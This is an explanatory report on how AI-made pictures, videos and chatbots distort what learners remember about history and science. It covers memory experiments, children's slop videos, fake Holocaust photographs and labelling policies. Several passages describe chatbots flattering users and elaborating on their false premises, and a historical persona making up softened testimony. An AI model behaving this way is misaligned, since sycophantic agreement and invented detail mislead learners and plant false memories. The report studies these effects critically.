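In February 2024, Google's Gemini made pictures of German soldiers from 1943 that included Black and Asian people, and showed some of America's founders as people of colour. On 21 February, Google acknowledged that some of Gemini's historical pictures were inaccurate, and the next day it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The feature returned that August, at first for paying users. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

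DALL-E 3 made the Neanderthals too stereotypical, probably because its training pictures were. Google had tried to correct that kind of bias, but applied the correction to scenes where the historical record shows who was there. Varying the people makes sense for a picture of "a doctor", because doctors vary and the request doesn't specify one, but not for a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence.

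A general instruction to include more women and children would improve the Neanderthal pictures, because every surviving group must have had both, but it would introduce errors into a picture of a medieval monastery. A model therefore has to use information about the scene to determine when variety is accurate, which is harder than applying one rule to all pictures of people.

The public noticed Gemini's mistake within weeks because most adults know roughly what a German soldier in 1943 looked like. Far fewer know how much body hair is plausible on a Neanderthal, so DALL-E 3's errors did not cause a similar scandal. A young child might also have accepted Gemini's pictures of the soldiers.

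### Whether AI can make a "historical image"

Historians disagree about whether pupils should make such pictures. The American Historical Association (2025) published guiding principles for AI in history teaching, the first from a major professional association according to Ruchniewicz's *AI in History Education*. The association warns that AI images of the past are "fabrications based on statistical patterns" and make the past look more fully known than it is. But a sample policy at the end of the principles allows students to have AI produce "a historical image" for a paper or presentation if they label it as AI-generated, discuss how they made it and do not share it outside the classroom.

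Mary Lewis, a historian of France at Harvard, objected to the policy in Perspectives Daily (2026), which the association publishes. Lewis agreed with the warning and was therefore shocked by the policy. In Lewis's view, AI can only simulate historical images, not produce them.

Part of this dispute is about what "historical image" means, since the term can refer to an image made in the past or a newer image that depicts it. A poster from 1968 is evidence about 1968, and no AI system can produce more evidence of that kind. But people have always made new images of the past, including every museum diorama, and those aren't evidence either. The important difference is whether someone can explain the choices in the image. An illustrator who gives a Neanderthal a hide cloak can point to the evidence for it or admit to guessing, whereas DALL-E 3 added glass vessels for no historical reason.

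Archaeologists at Pompeii recently used AI to reconstruct the image of someone who died in the eruption of 79 CE, as DW's *Fact check* (2026) reports. Experts can correct such an image before anyone else sees it, which a pupil cannot do. Roland Meyer, a media scholar at the University of Zurich, is still sceptical of using AI to fill gaps in the record. He told DW that AI images of the past are "not a window into the past, but a mirror of our present". On that view, the images are evidence about the present. C²DH's *How AI sees the past* (2026) describes the work of Frédéric Clavert, a historian at the University of Luxembourg who uses AI to study collective memory, the picture of the past that a group shares. The images of stooped Neanderthals might be useful for this because they show which old ideas are still in circulation.

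Lewis prefers to have students alter a real image. In autumn 2024, Lewis's class examined posters that art students made during the May 1968 protests in Paris. Each student then updated one for the present and wrote about what the change lost or revealed. One poster mocked de Gaulle's control of the news by showing rows of identical houses with television aerials shaped like the Cross of Lorraine, the symbol of his wartime resistance. A student turned it into a criticism of TikTok, and pointed out that a single broadcaster had far more power in 1968 than any one outlet has now. Students could use AI if they submitted their prompts and reflected on what it meant to leave out their own labour, but none of them used it.

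Others see value in generating pictures. *Imagining the Past* argues that students practise interpreting sources when they both make and criticise AI images. Heinrich Ammerer's *Digital déjà vus*, published in June 2026 in UCL Press's special article series *Investigating the Relationship Between Generative Artificial Intelligence and History Education*, examines how image generators "s(t)imulate" historical thinking. As the pun suggests, a class might think harder about the past because it has a picture to dispute, or it might skip the thinking because the picture already looks finished.

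Which of these happens probably depends on what students can compare the picture with. Lewis's class had the original posters, but there are no original pictures of Neanderthal life. A teacher could instead put an AI picture next to a century-old diorama and a recent reconstruction, and ask what evidence supports each detail. Labeling the picture as AI-made is no substitute for this, partly because students may remember the picture after they have forgotten the label.

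## False memories from films, edited pictures and chatbots

Someone who realizes today that a picture or statement is false may still remember it as true next month. Psychologists use the term "false memory" for a recollection of something that never happened or that happened differently. Much of their research on false memories concerns witnesses to crimes, but films can also distort what students remember of a history text.

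In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), undergraduates read short, accurate texts about historical topics and watched five-minute clips from popular films about some of them. Each clip contained one detail that agreed with the text and one that contradicted it. For example, in *Glory*, most recruits to a Black regiment in the American Civil War are former slaves from the South, but most of the real recruits were free men from the North. A week later, the students answered questions about the texts in their own words.

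When a film and a text agreed, students recalled the fact about 50 percent more often than after reading the text alone. When the two disagreed, students gave the film's version up to half the time, according to *Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis. A second experiment, with 54 more students, had similar results. *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that students were often confident in these wrong answers and that some thought they had read them in the text.

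These students had read the correct answer, unlike a pupil who only asks a chatbot. But the clips contained one error for every matching detail, a much worse ratio than a good chatbot's. If students recalled 40 percent of facts from a text alone (an invented figure), a film that repeated 19 of those facts and contradicted one would add about 3.8 correct memories and at most half a false one. A mostly accurate film therefore probably adds more correct memories than false ones.

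### Warnings that name the error

Before each clip, students received no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning about the error in that clip. The general warning was about as useful as no warning, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. But the specific warning removed the effect completely, according to the university's account, or "substantially" reduced it, according to the paper's abstract, which is the safer reading. Butler told Live Science that students might eventually forget the warning and remember only the error.

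In a later study with the same main title, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, students told to watch for inaccuracies in the films picked up as much misinformation as the others. Even those who spotted an error sometimes gave it as the answer later. Telling students afterwards what the errors were helped a good deal. A teacher who has pupils look for mistakes in ChatGPT's answers should therefore go through the right answers at the end.

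Specific warnings are much harder to give for chatbots than for films. A teacher can prepare one for *Glory* because every class sees the same film, but 30 pupils who ask a chatbot about the regiment may get 30 different answers. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is a general warning, and general warnings did little to help Butler's students.

Explaining how memory works may help somewhat. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* describes experiments in which people kept relying on information after it was retracted. Explaining this tendency to them in detail reduced it, and adding a plausible alternative to the retracted claim reduced it further, but did not eliminate it. If a pupil has learned that Julius Streicher wrote *Der Giftpilz*, telling them that Streicher published it and Ernst Hiemer wrote it is probably better than only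 telling them that the first answer was wrong.

### Edited pictures and videos

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether AI-edited pictures change what people remember of the originals. They showed 200 American adults 24 pictures for about five seconds each. The pictures included everyday scenes, news photos and documentary images. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Afterward, each of four groups of 50 looked at a different second set of pictures or five-second videos.

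For two of the groups, the researchers had used AI tools to edit 12 of the 24 pictures. They added a military vehicle to one scene, for example, and removed signs of melting ice from another. Finally, everyone answered a question about each original picture, such as whether a bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The table covers the 12 pictures that had edited versions.

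| Second set | Wrong about the original | Right about the original | Confidence when wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pictures | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the same pictures | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

The researchers count every wrong answer as a false memory, so the first group's 18.9 percent measures ordinary forgetting and guessing. The effect of the edits is the increase above that rate. Edited pictures added 12.5 percentage points, and videos of edited pictures added 19.8, or about 2.4 more wrong answers out of 12. Turning the edited pictures into videos clearly reduced right answers, but the further increase in wrong answers could be due to chance. The groups did about equally well on the other 12 pictures.

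Some of these wrong answers may be guesses rather than memories. A participant who had looked at a street for five seconds without noticing whether it had a military vehicle would have only the second picture to go on, and could reasonably guess from that. But if participants had known they were guessing, they should have been less confident, and they were not.

Participants also knew that the second set was altered, because the instructions described it as filtered versions of the first and a label marked the pictures as AI-enhanced. Like Butler's general warning, neither identified the details to distrust. But every group saw the label, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done worse without it.

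### Chatbots that suggest false details

The same laboratory has tested chatbots in two experiments. In one, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 adults watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group took a memory test straight away, while the others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

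One group answered these questions on a form and another in a chat with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot that also commented on each answer. It used a language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with the participant. When someone confirmed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the footage had probably captured the car.

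| Group | False details remembered at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five false details, so participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot accepted 1.8 of them on average. The paper sometimes mistakenly describes the 36.4 percent as a share of users. These participants' false memories lasted the week, but the gap with the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group came to accept more of the false details. The questions in the first memory test may have suggested some of those details to the control group. The chatbot group's average confidence in its false memories was about twice the control group's at first (1.02 against 0.48) and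 still higher a week later (1.12 against 0.68). It was well below confidence in true memories, which was above 2 in every group.

When a learner brings an error to a sycophantic chatbot, it can behave much like a chatbot set up to mislead a witness, even without being instructed to. A pupil who has seen *U-571*, in which Americans set out to capture an Enigma cipher machine from a German submarine, might ask a chatbot how the Americans did it. In fact, the British navy captured enough material to break the German naval code. A chatbot that accepts the pupil's premise and adds convincing details would strengthen the film's error.

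In the second experiment, the chatbot itself introduced the falsehoods. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 adults read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they split into five groups of 36. One group had no contact with AI, two read an AI summary of the article, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o. In each pair of groups, one got accurate information and the other got a mix of accurate and false points. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had been in the article. Five of the questions were about the false points.

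People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, those who had read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the groups without misinformation, but that difference could be due to chance. An anonymous blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the rate of false memories with the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the rate in the group without AI. This figure needs some caution because the post incorrectly describes every participant as reading all three articles.

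Unlike in the picture experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, including the correct ones. They may have sensed that the conversation didn't quite match the article. This doubt could be useful if it led them to reread the article, but the experiment gave them no chance to do so.

The questions tested participants' memory of what the article had contained. In the blog post's example, the chatbot mentioned rumours that government grants for shop security were a cover for surveillance. Someone could falsely remember reading these rumours in the article without believing them. Believing them would be the more serious error for a learner, but this experiment didn't measure that.

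### Why false details last

One explanation is that people remember a statement for longer than they remember its source. This fits the students who thought they had read the film's errors in the text. People can also forget what they contributed to a piece of work themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 adults produced ideas and short texts, some alone and some with AI, and later misremembered which were which. A pupil who reads a textbook chapter and asks a chatbot about it the same evening could easily confuse what the book said with what the chatbot said.

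Some students who had caught a film's error still repeated it, so forgetting the source is probably not the whole explanation. Familiar statements also come to mind easily, and people may take this ease as a sign of truth. *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (Vanderbilt University, 2020) describes research led by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, in which 5-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults all judged repeated statements to be true more often than new ones. Knowing the subject did not prevent this. Fazio points out that relying on repetition works most of the time, since statements people hear often are more likely to be true. It works badly with a chatbot that makes the same mistake each time, as GPT-5.1 did on two of the physics questions, because asking again makes the mistake more familiar.

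However, a clear correction can outweigh familiarity, so that people remember a false story without believing it. *Debriefing works* presented people with made-up news stories, told them afterwards that the stories were false, and questioned about 1,500 of them again later. Their belief in the stories had fallen. They rated the earlier stories 18.9 for truth on average, compared with 22.1 for new made-up ones, although they were more likely to report remembering the earlier ones.

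Pictures might add to the problem by making a claim feel true even when they aren't evidence for it. A photo of an old sailing ship beside a claim about a mutiny makes the mutiny easier to imagine but doesn't show that it happened. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* notes that people may also assume that images beside news headlines show reality. An AI picture of a Neanderthal camp may mislead in both ways, because it is vivid and looks like a photograph.

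But words can create false memories just as effectively. *Face/Off* reports an experiment on invented remakes of popular films, in which deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos of people) produced no more false memories than written descriptions. It also cites an older study in which people either saw a doctored photo or read a misleading text suggesting that they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. Half of those who saw the photo formed a false memory, compared with 80 percent of those who read the text. One suggested reason is that readers have to imagine the scene, and what they imagine may feel more like their own memory.

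This makes it hard to accept the MIT Media Lab's conclusion from its three AI experiments that AI has an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The picture experiment had no group that read a false description, and neither chatbot experiment had a person play the chatbot's part. AI may matter more because it makes misleading pictures and conversations easy to produce than because each one has an unusually strong effect on memory.

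### What children take from stories

Older children sometimes pick up more false facts than younger ones. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) had children in the early school years listen to stories containing both true and false facts. On a later general knowledge test, children of all ages did better on questions whose correct answers had been in a story, but only the older children gave the stories' false facts as answers.

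The older children were also better at remembering which facts came from the stories, so forgetting the source cannot explain why they repeated more errors. Fazio and Marsh think the older children were better at forming memories of the false facts. This test is more relevant to school than the AI experiments, because children had to say what was true, not what they had heard.

*The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in memory for videos. In four experiments, people heard about details that fitted a video but had not appeared in it. Older children and adults accepted more of these details than younger children did. Most earlier studies had found the opposite. The difference may lie in how well the false details fitted, because someone who understands a scene will find a fitting detail more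 plausible and easier to remember. If so, a little knowledge could make learners more likely to remember a plausible error in a history lesson, even though more knowledge would help them notice it.

The wording of picture books matters with younger children. Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014), in *Do cavies talk?*, read books about three unfamiliar animals (cavies, oxpeckers and handfish) to 70 children aged 3 to 5. All the drawings were realistic, but half of the children heard factual language and half heard the animals described as if they were people. In one book that treated the animals as people, a mother cavy tucks her babies into bed and tells them not to be afraid. Right after each book, a second experimenter showed the child a photo of the real animal and asked about it.

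Children learned the true facts about equally well from both kinds of book. But those who had heard the humanised versions gave real animals human traits on 63 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 47 percent for the others. The difference came from questions about behaviour and emotions, such as whether cavies talk. It was largest among 5-year-olds, at 60 percent against 37, though the researchers could not show that the effect varied with age. Some questions, such as whether oxpeckers have friends, had no clear answer. A chatbot that explains science to small children through a chatty animal could have the same effect even if everything it said about what the animal eats and where it lives was true.

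Young children often reject too much when deciding which parts of a story apply to the real world, according to *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea, 2018). Children aged 4 to 8 are more likely to call an unlikely event impossible than to accept an impossible one. They also tend to apply less of what they learn from fantastical stories than from realistic ones. A talking cavy can show a child that a book is partly make-believe, but there is no similar clue in a chatbot's wrong date or a lifelike picture of a Neanderthal with a metal knife.

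No study seems to have followed what children remember of AI-made history or science over several weeks. The picture and chatbot experiments tested only adults, on material that mattered little to them, and the longest gap before a memory test was one week, in the robbery video experiment. Children could remember a subject differently if they care about it or return to it in class. To find out, researchers would need to give some children an AI account with planted errors and others a correct one, then question both groups on the same day and again a month or two later. They would also need to ask separately what the AI had told the children and what the children now believe, since a child may remember an error but no longer believe it.

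## Fabricated history and science in online videos and photographs

In the false-memory experiments, researchers made the misleading material themselves and showed it to a few hundred adults who had agreed to take part. On social media, people make false pictures and videos to earn money or push a political view, and the platforms' software shows these to users who didn't ask for them. Journalists call the cheap, mass-produced kind "AI slop".

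### Animals from eggs and misspelled states

In one AI-made version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" on YouTube, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. The New York Times found the video during an investigation published in February 2026 and reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). Reporters reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. They played videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through the short videos YouTube suggested next. In one 15-minute session, more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-made pictures, though other sessions may have had far fewer.

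A 10-second video shows a wolf cub, a tiger cub and a young goat all hatching from eggs. Zhang (2026) describes it in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that summarises reports from Spain, Canada and Britain. Zhang also mentions a road-safety cartoon in which a child crossing the street turns into a balloon and floats away. The account that makes these road-safety videos had posted more than 4,000 videos in about a year.

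Other videos get school facts wrong. *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a song about the American states with subtitles such as "Conmecticut" and "Louggisslia", and a video about vowels that shows consonants. In a song about riding in a car, the children sing that green means right. The car song's channel, Jo Jo Funland, had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day, while *Sesame Street* has posted about 3,900 in 20 years.

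Some of the makers do not wish to deceive anyone. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori school teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, told the Times that making AI videos for children had become a full-time job, and pointed out that ordinary children's television also relies on visual effects. Sullivan reports that many other makers are Americans hoping to make money quickly. A video promoting the business as a "huge opportunity" had more than 335,000 views.

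The reports show that these videos exist and that YouTube recommends them, but it is much less certain what children learn from them. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics, told Sullivan that the videos could wire a child's brain "in incorrect ways", but none of the reports describes an experiment in which children watched such videos and then answered questions about animals or states. The closest evidence is the picture-book study, in which children who heard about talking cavies attributed more human traits to real animals.

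A video of a hatching horse may do less harm than it seems, because children have long seen cartoons in which storks deliver babies, and they also hear about animals from other people. The misspelled state names may mislead more, because they don't look like make-believe to a child who is learning to read. The most serious errors may involve safety rather than knowledge. Sullivan describes videos of babies eating whole grapes, which can choke them, and honey, which can give them botulism. Parents could copy these videos as easily as children could.

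### Science for older children

In Scientific American's *Kids See a Lot More Misinformation Than We Think*, Evan Orticio, who led the experiments with the zorpies, describes AI-made videos aimed at somewhat older children. The videos claim that aliens live on Neptune, that ancient pyramids generated electricity and that humans don't cause climate change, and they are often presented as educational. Orticio writes that YouTube "reliably" shows children such videos, but he doesn't name any channels or give view counts.

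Carla Engelbrecht, who has made children's media for *Sesame Street* and PBS Kids, lists "Confidently Wrong Slop" among five kinds of supposedly educational AI video (*5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*). She is also one of Sullivan's main sources, so the two accounts are not independent. Her work developing a tool to detect AI slop gives her both expertise and a stake in the problem.

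Asking a chatbot about a suspicious video can make matters worse. An AI-made video of a two-headed black bear reached 4.3 million viewers on X, according to Jack Keller of the group Friends of Animals. When people asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether it was real, Grok wrongly answered that the footage was real but showed a mother bear carrying her cub. A novice would find this convincing because it replaces the two-headed bear with a plausible explanation.

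### Invented photographs of the Holocaust

Fake photographs from Nazi concentration camps spread widely on Facebook in 2025. One shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, supposedly Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz. No record of her exists, according to *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026), an AFP report in the Daily Tribune. Another photograph illustrates the story of "Hank", an invented Czech violinist at Auschwitz.

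A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many such pictures to a network of people in Pakistan who earned money through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays some users whose posts attract many views. Fazal Rahman, who belongs to the same Facebook groups but denies making Holocaust pictures, told the BBC that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it appealed to viewers in rich countries. He estimated that a Western view was worth eight times as much as an Asian one, which helps explain why people in Pakistan write about European history in English. Rahman had not known what "Holocaust" meant. In one instructional video, a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to post about, and its suggestions included the Holocaust.

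Some people fabricate history for reasons other than money. On 13 January 2026, German memorials, including those at Dachau, Buchenwald and Bergen-Belsen, published an open letter to social media platforms. The letter, Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), distinguishes "content farms", which want clicks, from people who want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victims and perpetrators. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, gave AFP the example of pictures of well-fed prisoners, which make the camps seem less terrible than they were.

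In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) analysed a later sample of 100 Facebook posts, collected between June and August 2026 and mainly about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Most of the fakes were sentimental, and the most common stories were hopeful or heroic ones about liberation and solidarity. The AI photographs mostly imitated historical ones, while the videos looked more like feature films. The proportions might differ for Auschwitz, since Possin concentrated on one camp. Someone who learned about the camps from these posts could accept that the Holocaust happened and still get a badly wrong idea of it, because most prisoners' stories did not end in a rescue.

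The memorials also fear that people will start to doubt genuine photographs. There is some evidence of this, because the Auschwitz Memorial told the BBC that users had begun to dismiss its own posts as AI-generated, though it did not report how many. Wagner also attributed Hitler salutes by some young visitors to the trivialising or denial of the Holocaust. These remarks are not evidence that AI pictures caused the salutes, which Wagner linked particularly to areas where far-right thinking is dominant.

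### Accounts that invent history

Other accounts cover whatever history attracts viewers. *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) describes accounts that use an AI voice and AI pictures to tell a "lost" story about slavery or Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. Greene argues that viewers who learned little Black history at school can't check such stories. This is plausible, but Greene doesn't identify any of these accounts or say how many views they had, despite the "millions" in the title. Most of the fakes Greene documents are of other kinds, such as videos of Martin Luther King shoplifting and of invented women selling food stamps. Greene also sells a history newsletter that competes with these accounts.

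China has a better-documented case. In August 2026, *5分钟就能用AI生成1条伪史视频* ("AI can make a false-history video in five minutes"), from the television programme 经视直播, relayed a Litchi News report about clips on several video platforms. Some claimed that the ancestors of the Chinese were gods from the Moon, or that a mythical mountain had once connected the Moon to the Earth. Others claimed that Westerners are "sheep people". A reporter made such a clip with AI in less than five minutes.

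Experts in the report explain that these clips turn complicated history into a hidden truth, and viewers enjoy feeling that they have seen through the official account. The claim that the pyramids generated electricity probably has the same appeal. The idea of a hidden truth also makes it harder to correct the clips with a textbook, because a pupil who finds nothing in it about Moon ancestors may take the omission as proof that someone is hiding the information.

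DW examined three AI videos, including one that supposedly came from a security camera at Chernobyl in 1986 and another that animates the photograph of American soldiers raising a flag on Iwo Jima in 1945. These videos could have been real because cameras existed in 1945 and 1986, whereas most viewers know that nobody filmed ancient Rome. DW considers fakes most dangerous when they could be real and genuine footage of the period exists, because large numbers of fakes could crowd out the real records.

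Established broadcasters also use AI-generated scenes. In an episode of *Terra X History*, from the German public broadcaster ZDF, one such scene shows men in three-cornered hats plotting in a smoky Boston tavern in 1773. Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die historische Wahrheit egal ist*, argues that such scenes reveal more about popular culture's idea of the past than about the events. Documentaries have long used actors for similar scenes, which may have been no more accurate. But viewers have less reason to question where a detail came from when the broadcaster has a good reputation.

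### What the view counts measure

Some of the audience figures for these videos and pictures have passed through several reports and lost their context on the way.

| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 63 billion views | 278 popular channels that specialise in low-quality AI videos, not only for children | The video-editing company Kapwing; Zhang took it from the Guardian |
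| Almost 50,000 plays | The car song, over five months | Sullivan |
| 1.2 billion views | Everything one Facebook account posted over four months, including fake Holocaust pictures | Apparently the account's own post, which the BBC saw |
| 4.3 million viewers | The two-headed bear on X | Keller |

Sullivan also cites Kapwing for the claim that about 21 percent of YouTube's feed is low-quality AI video. Zhang limits the claim to new users, putting such videos at about 20 percent of what YouTube recommends to them. Established users might see many more such videos or hardly any.

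Sources disagree about how much of this reaches YouTube Kids, the separate app for children up to 12. Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, reports on a letter from the campaign group Fairplay and more than 200 other groups and experts, who want YouTube to ban AI videos from the app. The headline goes well beyond the evidence. The Times sent YouTube three examples from the app, and Sullivan found none of the reviewed videos there. Many families use the main site, however, so keeping such videos off the app would protect only some children.

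View counts also don't show how many children watched a video, or how many believed it. One toddler may play the same song 30 times, and YouTube may play a video in an empty room. The reports give no view counts for the pseudo-scientific videos, the invented Black history or the Chinese clips.

### Chatbots that play historical figures

A learner can also talk to an invented version of a real person. In January 2025, the German historian Henrik Schönemann tried a chatbot that played Anne Frank on SchoolAI, an American platform for schools. In the exchanges he published, the chatbot answered questions about who was to blame for Frank's death with encouragement to learn from the past. A pupil who already knew about the Nazis would find this evasive, but one who didn't could conclude that nobody in particular was responsible.

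A persona like this is usually an ordinary language model instructed to answer as a particular person. It produces whatever that character would plausibly say, including descriptions of feelings that nobody recorded. Anne Frank's diary ends on 1 August 1944, three days before her arrest, and she left no account of Auschwitz or of Bergen-Belsen, where she died. Nobody knows what she felt on the train, although other prisoners described similar journeys, so if a pupil asks, a model that stays in character has to make up an answer.

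Invented details are harder to spot when the model writes in the first person. A biographer can write that Anne was probably frightened, but a model writing as Anne leaves out the "probably" because she would not describe her own feelings that way. A sentence from the diary then looks the same as one the model has just produced.

Softening probably has a different cause. Developers want a classroom chatbot to avoid upsetting children, which conflicts with giving an honest account of a genocide. The diary's most famous line, about people being good at heart, may add to the problem. Anne Frank wrote it in hiding, before she had seen the camps, so a persona that repeats it when asked about Bergen-Belsen would attribute to her an opinion she may no longer have held.

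There is still a case for role-play, because pupils can ask a historical figure about whatever interests them, and a conversation may hold their attention longer than a textbook page. Politik & Kultur's *Das mnemonische Paradoxon* describes digital avatars of witnesses and personalised history lessons from chatbots as promising, provided developers build them responsibly on good data. In their open letter, the memorials also accept that AI can be useful in teaching.

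Much depends on where the words come from. The USC Shoah Foundation, an American archive of testimony, filmed Holocaust survivors answering hundreds of questions each. Software matches a visitor's question to the closest recorded answer, which may be irrelevant but is always in the survivor's own words. For people who died long ago, a teacher could use an openly fictional character, such as a mill worker in 1840s Manchester, and have pupils look for evidence for the character's claims. The model will still make mistakes about the mills, but it won't attribute invented words to a real victim.

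### What an AI label tells the viewer

Fairplay and the memorials both want platforms to label all AI-generated content. In June 2025, Chen, Lai and colleagues tested the effects of labels on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in a county town in Henan, China (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026). Each student saw six replies from AI accounts to social media posts, and six news posts with AI-generated pictures. Three of the news posts were true and three were false.

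The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The first group saw no labels. The second saw simple labels, with "AI social bots" beside the account name and "Image is AI-generated" under the news posts. Students in the third group could point at the account label to see an explanation that a large language model powered the replies. Under the news posts, they saw a label with an explanation that the AI had learned from a large number of images and an instruction to "carefully discern".

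| Material | Simple label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from AI accounts | More trust in the account and more willingness to interact than with no label | No clear change from no label |
| News posts with AI pictures | Less trust in the content than with no label | Less willingness to share than with no label |

Students may have trusted the labelled accounts more because the label seemed honest, as some suggested in interviews, but an account that is open about using AI can still give wrong answers. The replies were mostly small talk about feelings and current events, so the experiment doesn't show how a label would affect trust in a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis.

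The lower trust in the news posts would be helpful if it applied mainly to the false ones, but Chen and colleagues found no difference between true and false news. Students seem to have answered one set of questions after seeing all six posts, which would have made a difference hard to detect. The labels also did not improve AI literacy overall. In interviews, students tended to mistake unlabelled AI content for human work and to doubt labelled content too much.

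These results need confirmation because only 54 questionnaires were usable and the researchers examined many outcomes, so some differences could be due to chance. The detailed news label added both a technical explanation and a warning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Students spent less time looking at posts with the longer label (about 2.3 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the simple one), which is a reason to keep labels short.

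The Chinese false-history clips suggest that viewers can be misled even when a video is labelled as AI-generated. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and nearly all the clips carried an AI label, but many viewers still thought the clips were real and agreed with them. The report doesn't count these viewers, and some comments may have been jokes. Other commenters may have understood the label, since a viewer can know that AI drew the mountain reaching to the Moon and still believe that the mountain existed.

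A "made with AI" label on a photograph does not show which claims in the post are false. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) describes how Peter Kraus, a retired Australian obstetrician who survived Nazi persecution as a child, found a Facebook post about his life with a supposed photograph of him aged eight. The boy in the picture was not Kraus and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The text also gave the wrong birth year and country and falsely placed him in Auschwitz. His train never got there because a bomb had destroyed a bridge. Kraus said of the post, "It is made up, but not totally." He is a real person, and he did become a doctor in Australia.

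A label that named the error would be more useful, as specific warnings were in the film experiments. But someone would have to check each post to write the label, and an account that posts 50 times a day can outpace the checkers.

Patchy labelling can also mislead viewers, who may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. In Possin's sample, Facebook had labelled 34 percent of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16 percent of the videos. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 historical pictures a pupil sees are AI-made, and that the platform labels 34 percent of those. About 13 of the 93 unlabelled pictures would then be AI-made. That is 14 percent, compared with 20 percent of all the pictures, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a photograph is real.

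### What the platforms require

Since May 2026, YouTube has placed its AI label below longer videos and on top of short ones, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. It has also begun to detect AI content automatically when the creator doesn't declare it. But the prominent label is only for photorealistic material, and any notice for an animated video appears in the expanded description, which few parents will open. Most of the AI videos that reach small children seem to be animated, so they don't get the prominent label, and neither does the hatching horse. In April, YouTube told Fortune that it was developing labels for YouTube Kids but gave no date.

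A label does not by itself affect whether YouTube recommends a video or pays its creator. YouTube has taken stronger action against channels that journalists found first. After the Times sent it five channels, it stopped all five from earning advertising money and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also terminated several channels after Sullivan's report.

Meta's rules long required labels on realistic video and audio, but according to a Meta help page, images did not need them, so the requirement did not cover the Holocaust fakes. Meta told the BBC that the fake camp photographs did not break its content rules, but it removed several of the accounts for spam and impersonation. According to Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, none of the American social media companies replied to the memorials' letter. TikTok replied that it wanted to stop such accounts from earning money.

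In September 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). On 2 December, Meta extended its labelling requirement for AI content to photorealistic images (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*). Facebook and Instagram now limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI content. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, they will stop recommending it to new users.

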